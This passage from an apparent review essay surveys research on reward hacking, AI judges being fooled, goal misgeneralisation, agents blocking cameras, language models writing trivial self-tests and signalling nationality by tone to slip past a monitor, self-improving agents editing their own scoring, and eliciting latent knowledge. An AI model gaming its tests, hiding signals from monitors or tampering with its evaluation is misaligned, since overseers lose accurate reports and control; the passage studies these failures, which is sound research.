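Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, varied the judge across 12 pairings of small models with AI judges. No model's average accuracy on new problems rose by more than 4 points, although the judges accepted more answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance rates. In one pairing, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The strongest judge accepted one answer that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total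 as 31 instead of 41.

Stronger judges were fooled less often. Late in training, the strongest one accepted about half of the wrong answers it saw, and the others accepted between 76% and 99%. Wang also trained both models on correct answers. This raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but produced no detectable gain in the smaller one, so the judges' errors don't fully explain why the smaller model didn't improve.

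A model doesn't generalise from every mistake its judge makes. In 814 runs, Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or abstain. If a judge rewarded a single wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question only. But one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states, and the model it trained abstained on 98% of new questions of that kind. Overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal the loss. For the food in the room, this suggests that a labeller's occasional slips matter much less than a class of objects the labeller always gets wrong, as we would expect with good replicas.

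A stronger judge that developers keep out of training can catch some of these problems, but it can be fooled too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model as this "gold standard". When the training judges gave scores without reasoning first, the trained models' scores from those judges kept rising while their gold-standard scores fell, which exposed the problem. When the training judges reasoned first, the gold-standard scores rose too. Someone had to read the outputs to discover that the models had learned to write text that persuaded a judge to give a high score without doing the task. The same trick worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, where a model with 8 billion parameters beat a much stronger one about 90% of the time in creative writing.

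### Can labellers get help?

One remedy is to change how the judge works. In Zhou's experiment, a judge told to recompute the answer while looking at the model's solution still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but it accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's. When Zhou used this second judge as the source of reward, the inflation didn't appear. But the judge could solve about 93% of these problems by itself. The method helps less in the case people worry about, where the trained model is better at the task than its judge.

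Debate is meant for cases where the human labeller can be fooled. A second AI system criticises the first one's answer, and the judge reads both. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, the solver, on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, which was rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that the solver didn't win, both the judge's verdicts and the solver's answers stayed accurate for much longer.

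Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward, so debate closed 45% of the gap between training without debate and training with the answer key. The stability matters more than this small gain of two points, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

In early runs without a word limit, though, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured long texts. This meant that a second system was now fooling the judge. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but the objections were then sometimes too short to explain enough. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a fooled judge unless something restrains the players. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic exploited the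 judge with spurious criticisms.

Results from debates without training are mixed as well. Kenton and colleagues' review mentions early studies in which human debaters didn't significantly improve human judges' accuracy on reading questions, and a later one in which strong human debaters improved it but GPT-4 debaters didn't. Some comparisons may also overstate debate's advantage over the usual alternative, a single adviser. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that the adviser can look artificially weak if the experiment forces it to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse.

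The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers settle their disagreements step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with the cooperative procedure, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The study used a single pair of advisers for these figures, so they are suggestive at most.

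In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic saw the same problem and the same written solution as the judge. It could point out a mistake the judge had overlooked, and the judge could check. A critic who saw only the same terminal log as the human couldn't point out the error message, because it isn't in the log. A critic with access to the terminal could report the failure, but the assistant could deny it, and the human would need some way to check which was right.

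## What have trained systems done when they could fool the measurement?

When a trained system gets a good reading without the result that the reading stands for, it may have been aiming at the reading or repeating something that happened to earn reward in training, or it may never have learned anything about the intended result. The most direct way to find out is to train a system on data that fit two goals and then test it where the goals conflict.

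### A coin that never moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game whose character starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going for the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

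Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. To separate it from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. Either the agent is pursuing some reward function *R*, or it is following some fixed rule that needn't have a goal. If the agent is pursuing a reward function, the probability of its path is

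*p*(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*),

where the sum runs over the possible reward functions and η(*R*) is the prior probability of each. The probability under a fixed rule is a similar sum over rules. An agent misgeneralises if it earns little reward but pursuit of some reward function explains its path better.

In a small grid world, this method put the probability of being goal-directed at 99.99% for an agent that walked to the goal's old location, and at 7% for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The sums are too large to compute for a game like CoinRun, so the claim that agents are goal-directed in that game is based on their visible behaviour.

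CoinRun had no faulty sensor. The reward was correct in every level, and an agent that ran past the coin didn't get the 10 points it was worth. So the agents were pursuing something that had always accompanied the coin and the reward, rather than either one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, where the goal that developers give a system is a poor proxy. Sensor tampering can involve both problems, but CoinRun tests only whether a system learns the intended goal from data that also fit another one.

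Another of the 2021 experiments is closer to the fake sandwich. Agents in a maze collected keys and earned reward only for using them to open chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped the agents earn more reward. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying. The agent's input was the pixels on the screen, and the displayed keys looked much like the keys in the maze.

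### What the coin agents had learned

Each agent in these experiments had an actor, which chose the actions, and a value function, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The two learned together. Langosco and colleagues looked at the value function's estimates for 950 images from CoinRun. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

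They then let the agents walk through the wall at the end of the level. In a typical run, the value function gave its highest estimate just before the wall, where the coin used to be. If the actor had learned to seek that spot, it would have stopped there, but it walked through the wall all 114 times. In the same training, the value function had learned to substitute a place beside a wall for the coin, while the actor had learned to substitute a direction. It may therefore be wrong to assume that a trained system has a single goal.

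The agents may not have noticed the coin at all. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent in the original way and let it hand control to an expert when it was unsure what to do. It mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin.

Trinh and colleagues trained two further programs to decide when the agent should ask, to see what better timing would look like. One took the screen as input and asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other took only the agent's internal representation of the screen as input. It asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with the coin absent, mostly near ledges. The researchers take this to suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

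If so, the agent had never formed a goal that involved the coin, so it didn't prefer the end of the level to the coin. The evidence is indirect, though, and the earlier results don't fit this explanation perfectly. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so it probably influenced them slightly.

Chance can also affect which goal a system learns. In another of the 2021 tests, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to investigate the cause of this preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*.

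Digital images store the amounts of red, green and blue separately, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using the red values, the green values or both. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave agents a choice between a red line and a green line on a black background, many had no strong preference, and the rest split roughly evenly. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the levels it trained on. Agents that favoured the green line over the red one also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour therefore came from an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

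They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If one training run in 500 can produce an unusual goal, tests of one trained system don't tell us much about the next system trained the same way.

### How many separating cases are enough?

When Langosco and colleagues separated the goals in CoinRun by putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. Other tasks need more such levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies the question with a mouse that earns a reward of 1 for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze.

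Suppose the cheese is somewhere other than the corner in a share α of the training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point of reward in each of those levels, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. Real training never finds exactly the best behaviour. If it can stop anywhere within ε of the best average reward, and α is no larger than ε, it can produce a mouse that ignores the cheese. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the levels and training can stop anywhere within 2% of the best score, the corner-seeking mouse scores well enough.

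This only shows that the wrong goal can survive training, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents in three small environments. In two of them, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until the right and wrong goals required different behavior in about 10% of the levels. In the third, where the wrong goal was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

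They also tried a method that chooses training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the method trains it on those levels more often. In the maze with the cheese in the corner, every version of this method worked when 1% of the levels separated the goals. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible reward exactly, worked in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 separated them. A version that had to estimate that reward did worse than ordinary training in an environment with keys and chests. If no level separated the goals, the method had none to select unless it could edit existing levels into ones that did.

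All this depends on an assumption that Abdel Sadek and colleagues state: the reward must be correct in the levels that distinguish between the goals. Sensor tampering makes the reward incorrect in those levels, so choosing levels by regret could make things worse. Suppose some levels contain a piece of wax that triggers the reward and is easier to reach than the cheese. A mouse that goes only for real cheese gets less observed reward there than it could. The method would count this shortfall as regret, show the mouse more levels with wax, and so train it to go for the wax.

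### A camera that the agent can block

The agents in the coin and cheese experiments had no way to tamper with anything. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe Camera Dropbox, a small world where the agent can block a camera. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid and can push two boxes towards a hole in the corner. The designers want it to put only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when a camera pointed at the hole detects a box going in. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can get both into the hole.

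The agent observes a reward of 1 for every box it pushes in. The intended reward, which it never sees, is 1 for the first box and −1 for each additional box. Each step also carries a 0.01 penalty to discourage delay. Ignoring this penalty, pushing in one box earns 1 on both measures, while blocking the camera and pushing in two earns an observed reward of 2 and an intended reward of 0.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports how often each happened in the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The last two columns of the table below combine those rates with the scores above, leaving out the step cost.

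| Training method | Tampered | Put in one box as intended | Average observed reward | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 1.91 | 0.08 |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high reward at any later point. Under MONA, the agent in state *s* chooses the action *a* that maximises only

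*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. Pushing a box in front of the camera earns nothing at that moment. It pays off only when the second box goes in, and that reward doesn't count towards the earlier step. The overseer has no reason to approve of the step either, so training never strengthens it.

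Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the short horizon prevented the tampering by letting the agent take more future steps into account while keeping the overseer's estimates perfect. The tampering came back, though at a longer horizon when the agent needed several boxes to block the camera. They also started one set of runs from an agent that always tampered, and MONA trained the tampering out of it, so MONA does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

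The overseer in this experiment was unusually well informed, because Farquhar and colleagues calculated its estimates from the best policy for the intended reward and then added varying amounts of random noise. Heath replaced it with a program that learned from examples which steps tend to lead to tampering. In the best run, the agent never tampered, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to tamper.

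MONA also can't stop tampering that takes a single step, and systems trained with it miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems.

The 91.5% result is strong evidence that ordinary training strengthens tampering once an agent comes across it. The agents found out during training that blocking the camera increased the observed reward, much as the agent in the apricot problem does once the trainers lift the limits on its actions. From then on, the data no longer fit both goals, so the result isn't evidence about which goal an agent would learn from data that contain no tampering. It also doesn't show that the agents were aiming at the reward, since a habit of pushing a box in front of the camera would produce the same behaviour.

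### A button that pays everything at once

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, gave agents a simpler way to tamper and publicly registered a prediction before collecting the data. The agents explored small worlds with keys and doors. Besides the reward for completing the task, they received an extra reward that worked somewhat like hunger and was meant to guide their exploration.

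Each agent had four needs, one each for seeing new views, picking things up, dropping them, and opening or closing things. Every need *h* started an episode at 0.5, and the matching event reduced it. The agent's total drive was

*V* = Σ *w* · *h*²,

where *w* is the weight of each need, and the agent earned whatever amount *V* fell by. The weights came from a search that used 1,560 training runs, in which the agents had no way to tamper with their needs.

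Metoyer then trained new agents with an extra action that set all four needs to zero. The weights add up to about 2.56, so the drive at the start of an episode was 2.56 × 0.5², or 0.64. That is the most extra reward an agent can collect in an episode, so an agent that takes this action on the first step collects it all at once. Metoyer predicted that learning would collapse.

| | Without reset | With reset |
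|---|---|---|
| Training runs that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Average success rate during training | 83% | 14% |
| Extra reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |
| Steps spent pressing, last tenth of training | 0.004% | 7.9% |

The agents with the reset did worse than agents that had only the task reward. The task-reward agents averaged 29% and solved the task in 8 of 20 runs. That comparison used different random seeds, and Metoyer hadn't registered a test for it.

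An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press the reset button on 14.3% of steps. Early in training the agents pressed it more often than that, so training probably reinforced pressing for a while. Late in training they pressed it less often than chance, so the press rate doesn't support the conclusion that they became obsessed with the button. Metoyer treats the drop in success, not the number of presses, as the main evidence.

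The formula may explain why a few presses could do so much damage. After one press, the needs for picking up, dropping and opening are at zero, and with these weights they never grow back. Picking up the key then earns no extra reward, so the agent loses that guidance. An agent acting at random would press the reset within about seven steps on average, long before it found a key, so the collapse doesn't require an agent that seeks a high reading. An agent that wanted as much total reward as possible would press once and then also solve the task.

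The agents seem to have ended up lower than those with no extra reward, whereas lost guidance alone would only have brought them down to the same level. An agent loses a little reward as its need for new views grows back. Pressing the reset recovers this loss, so pressing it can keep looking worthwhile even though the agent gains nothing overall.

Metoyer's search had found a reward that helped agents learn, even on a task outside the search. That gave no protection against the reset, because the search could compare rewards only on what happened in its own environments, and none of them contained the reset. Trainers who choose between systems by their results can likewise compare them only on the situations that produced those results.

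### Language models that write their own tests

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* reported in 2024 that language models can progress from flattering users to tampering with their reward. Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model much less capable than current ones, on two tasks where it could influence how its work was scored.

In the first task, the model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program. Another model scored the tests on whether each was valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed.

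After 300 to 400 training steps, the model was writing reasonable programs, but its tests were becoming narrow. One problem asked for a program that capitalises the first and last letters of every word, and none of the model's test inputs contained more than one word. By about 500 steps it was cheating openly. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on a more general method of repeating one test ten times and writing a program that always returned the same value.

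The model trained without MONA got a high observed reward but did badly on tests that the researchers had kept back. The model trained with MONA, which simply sorted the list, got a lower observed reward but did better on those tests.

Each repeated test in the sorting example correctly stated what a sorting program should return, and the program did pass. Checking each test for accuracy therefore wouldn't reveal that the model had made the measurement useless. The researchers also suspect that a small penalty for long programs contributed. The penalty was 0.002 per character, so leaving out the sorting reduced it by 0.016.

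The experiment isn't a clean case of tampering without instructions. To leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues told the model that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. But they didn't tell it to write trivial tests, and the model trained with MONA got steadily better under the same instructions, so the difference between the two came from training.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based on its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

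With ordinary training, the model scored higher than that and hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the application described her as Welsh, but warned of "very little disposable income" when an otherwise identical application described her as English. When the researchers changed the nationalities in the applications but not the right answers, the model's score fell sharply, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality.

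The model doesn't seem to have started conveying nationality by tone in response to the monitor, though the result looks like learned evasion. In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's reward by mistake, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. The outcome was much the same, and the model still conveyed nationality by tone alone. The researchers think it already tended not to mention nationality before this training began. Training did reinforce the use of tone, because tone led to better decisions.

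MONA prevented the signalling here too, as long as its approval didn't depend on results. In a variant, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and scored the summary by the decision the copy made. The signalling returned, because the model learned which tone would sway the copy's decision.

### Agents that edit their own scoring

The experiments so far used worlds that researchers had designed to allow tampering. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* looked for tampering in systems that other teams had built for other purposes. The audit covered public records from four systems that repeatedly revise the software around a language model and keep the versions that do best. A fifth system, ScientistOne, does automated research and changes only its working files and settings.

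In the paper's opening example, most of a revision is harmless, but two lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it. The audit used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to look for edits like this in every round of revision. The last column shows the average number still present in the best agent at the end. For ADAS, the records don't show which earlier version each version came from.

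| System | Rounds with at least one flagged edit | Flagged edits per round | Still present in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The systems tampered with different things. In HyperAgents, 59% of the flagged edits were in the code that evaluates results. In ADAS, the largest group (42%) affected how the agent ran. DGM's edits were more spread out, with 30% affecting how results were recorded. A defence that protected only the scoring code would miss many of these edits.

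The audit flags an edit if it breaks any of seven obligations, such as keeping records accurate and complete, attributing results to the right version, and leaving protected files alone, regardless of the edit's purpose or its effect on the score. A careless change that loses some records could count as tampering, just as a faked score does, so these percentages don't measure how often the systems cheated.

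The auditor also makes mistakes. When the researchers tested it on edits they had planted, it found 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a round of ten harmless edits has a 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or 48%, chance of at least one false alarm. Ordinary edits may be easier to judge than the planted harmless ones, which the researchers had matched to the bad edits in location and apparent purpose. They also checked some of the auditor's findings by hand. Still, some of the difference between the systems could come from how many edits each makes per round. The true rates of tampering could also be higher, since the auditor missed a quarter of the planted cases.

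In HyperAgents and DGM, edits from the first ten rounds often survived to the end of runs that lasted 80 to 100 rounds. This could happen without any agent aiming for a high score. If an edit inflates the recorded result, even by mistake, the version that contains it scores higher than the others, so the system keeps it and builds on it. To test whether an agent is aiming for a high score, researchers would have to change what it believes about the scoring and see whether its edits change too, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

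## Can a system be trained to report what its sensors miss?

A system that plans ahead may have to predict both what a camera will show and what will happen out of its view. If it does, the system already has the information that the sensors miss, and its developers could try to train it to report that information. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examined whether any training method can do this reliably. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. Researchers often call the problem ELK.

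### A diamond in a vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. The owners can watch the room through a camera but don't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system does. The system includes a predictor, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that it predicts will lead to such a video.

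Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might result in a thief putting a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera and carrying the real one away. The predicted video would look perfect, so the search could select that sequence.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. But a model that always predicts that the camera will show a diamond would also be right about this plan. The argument is more convincing if the predictor is right about many similar plans, including those in which the screen slips and reveals the empty pedestal.

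The proposed remedy is a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answers were true, people could reject the plan without understanding how the trick works. The obvious way to train a reporter is to let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything it does, spot any tampering and label each case. The developers hope that the reporter's answers will still be true for plans that nobody can follow.

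### Two reporters with the same loss

To see what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag".

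The direct translator computes the variables in the person's model of the world from those in the predictor's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports where it is. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. If asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator would answer from the location it found, and the human simulator would answer as that person would.

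| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no | no |
| A thief puts up a screen, but its edge shows | no | no | no |
| A thief puts up a perfect screen | no | yes | none that people can trust |

Training minimises the loss, a measure of how far the reporter's answers differ from the labels. In the first three rows, both reporters match every label, so both have the lowest possible loss, and adding more cases like these wouldn't change that. The fourth row would separate them, but people can't label it correctly. If people mislabel even one case in a thousand, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and the direct translator doesn't, so training favours the simulator.

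This is the same difficulty as in the example with Bayes' rule, where no correctly labelled fake could count against the hypothesis that labels follow the labeller's verdict. But here the predictor represents the truth somewhere internally, so developers have more to work with than labels.

### Better labellers

Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, a breaker describes a case in which it would produce a bad reporter, and the builder tries again.

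The builder might begin by having one person operate the vault and try to fool another who only watches. The operator supplies the labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, but the observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, and training penalises it.

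The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, one who checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter matches every label the operator can supply, but it still fails if the AI finds a plan that exploits something no person knows, such as a way to corrupt the computer's memory through an obscure property of its transistors.

The builder can then give people AI assistants that do research and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that methods such as debate make these assistants completely honest. Even so, ordinary training might acquire some knowledge with far fewer resources than any process whose steps people can understand. The researchers want a solution that takes only slightly more resources than building the vault's AI without a reporter. Within that limit, the best-informed person may still know less than the predictor,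 and the reporter can simulate that person.

A more speculative proposal, imitative generalisation, is to search directly for the changes to a person's model of the world that would best help them predict the videos. But the best model might have no variable for diamonds. People who adopted it could predict the videos perfectly and still not know where the diamond was. They would have to work out how the model's variables correspond to familiar objects, which was the original problem.

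### Penalties on the wrong reporter

If labels can't distinguish the reporters, training could add to the loss a penalty that depends on how each reporter works. Both reporters have the same loss, so minimising the total would select the one with the lower penalty. This is in effect an attempt to choose the inductive bias deliberately.

The human simulator has to contain an entire model of human reasoning, whereas the direct translator only has to define a few human concepts in the predictor's terms, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator. The breaker points out that the human model has a fixed size, while translation can become more complicated as the predictor grows, so at some point the simulator becomes the simpler of the two. For example, if the predictor represents the room as quantum fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms to molecules to a diamond.

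Penalizing computing time looks better, though it could still favor the simulator. The translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to reason from the video afresh. But if the predictor has, say, ten trillion variables, looking up an answer may take a long time, and the simulator's reasoning could be quick if the training questions are easy for people. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less secure than the others, since someone might find training questions hard enough to slow the simulator down.

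Another penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The predictor computes the diamond's location, which the translator reads, before it computes the video people will see, which the simulator needs. The training process could therefore penalize a reporter according to how much computation goes into the values it reads. Suppose a thief puts up a screen that rips an hour later. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed it, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the screen rips.

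A more careful thief could defeat the penalty on computation. This thief first makes the camera show a safe diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. At this stage of the prediction, the theft is still uncertain, but it is already certain that people will think the diamond is safe. A reporter could therefore save time by stopping once it has established either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training, the penalty favours it, and the reporter will say that the diamond is safe when it isn't.

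Consistency checks compare answers across cases. In two nearly identical plans, the same trick might be visible in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that plan, and the mismatch might make people suspicious. The breaker responds with a reporter that finds a set of answers that will pass the checks, even if some are false. Such a set probably exists, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. It is less clear whether finding it would take less computation than translating the system's internal state into answers, and Christiano and colleagues say their argument on this point is far from conclusive.

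Methods that look for truth in real language models without being given any labels face a similar difficulty. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) discusses one such method, internal coherence maximisation, which looks for true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The method could instead find some other feature of the data that is more prominent to the model than truth, such as what a typical person believes, since people's beliefs are fairly consistent too.

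### Rewarding sensitivity to hidden changes

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for new strategies. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to ARC's *ELK prize results*.

One group of entries considered two worlds with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. A human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, but a direct translator doesn't. The entries therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, even when the video stays the same.

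A reporter can get this reward without giving true answers, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person watching the video would think it 90% likely that the diamond is safe. The reporter could output "safe" for 90% of the predictor's possible internal states and "stolen" for the rest, regardless of what those states represent. Its answers would then vary as required, and the person would find them all plausible. It would still match people's answers wherever they are certain, which includes all the labelled cases.

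Entrants proposed a better version, which also required the answers to be useful to a second AI, for instance one that tries to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from them. Random answers help very little with that. But the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words or, if the trainers standardise the wording, in its answers about details that the video leaves open, such as whether anyone tampered with the camera. The Alignment Research Center gave these entries prizes because this counterexample needs the extra assumption that such a code is easier to compute than the truth.

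Another entry proposed penalising sudden jumps in a system's answers when the world has hardly changed. Imagine a series of thefts in which the screen goes up twice as fast each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator outputs "stolen" for the slower attempts and then switches to "safe", although the world has hardly changed. But it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its picture of the room as sentences, adding the word "not" changes its internal state only slightly but describes a very different room, so even the direct translator's answers would jump.

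### What the counterexamples prove

By ARC's standard, a strategy fails once someone describes a coherent case, however unlikely, in which it would produce a bad reporter. The case counts only if the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and in some sense knows the right one, for example because its own predictions depend on it.

A counterexample therefore proves that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail or that no other strategy could succeed. Some of the cases are also rather unusual. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required new entries to handle, among other cases, a predictor that is arbitrarily large but has a shorter description than a person's view of the world, as when a few physical laws generate an enormous simulation. Nobody has shown that real predictors are like this.

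Christiano and colleagues are so strict because they fear that a method that works for human-level systems could fail soon afterwards, too quickly for anyone to develop another. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

The main objection is that ordinary training may produce the direct translator anyway. The predictor has already inferred what is happening, so putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer. Language models make this more plausible, because they learn human words for things long before anyone trains them to answer questions.

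In a popular version of this view, a system that is honest early in training will stay honest, because small adjustments can keep it so, while switching to simulating people would take a large one. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that learns a second way of predicting while keeping the first. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, a predictor can work out the next pattern cell by cell or by following gliders, which are shapes that move across the grid. Once it starts using gliders, the reporter needs a new translation for them. If simulating a person is easier than learning that translation, the reporter may end up honest about facts the predictor stores as cells but not about those it stores as gliders.

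### Is the truth easier to tell?

A newer argument for optimism comes from confessions, a method in which a language model does a task and then writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. The confession is rewarded only for honesty, and admitting to a cheat doesn't reduce the reward for the task. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is then the easiest way to earn reward in the confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so that cheating earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can show exactly how it cheated. If the judge accepts that account more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average.

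They tested this on writing tasks that set the number of words in each sentence, using a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, and the judge got worse at spotting violations as training went on. The same weak judge also scored the confessions, yet their accuracy in such cases rose to nearly 100%. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* reports that the rate of false negatives, in which the model misbehaves and doesn't admit it, averaged 4.4% across a wider set of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

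Whether this applies to the vault depends on what the judge can check. If a confession says that a sentence has the wrong number of words, anyone can count them. But a judge looking at a perfect video might accept "the diamond is safe" 95% of the time and "the diamond is gone" only 20% of the time, so the false report would be rewarded more often. That may change if the reporter can direct the judge to evidence, such as a faint reflection on the screen. So the argument covers tampering that people would recognise once it was pointed out. That is probably a large share of real cases, but it does not include a perfect screen. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer questions honestly and still not mention problems that nobody thought to ask about.

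### Models that know better

Experiments use models that give false answers to questions whose true answers the researchers know. An experiment can't reproduce a theft that nobody can detect, because the researchers couldn't score the model's answers.

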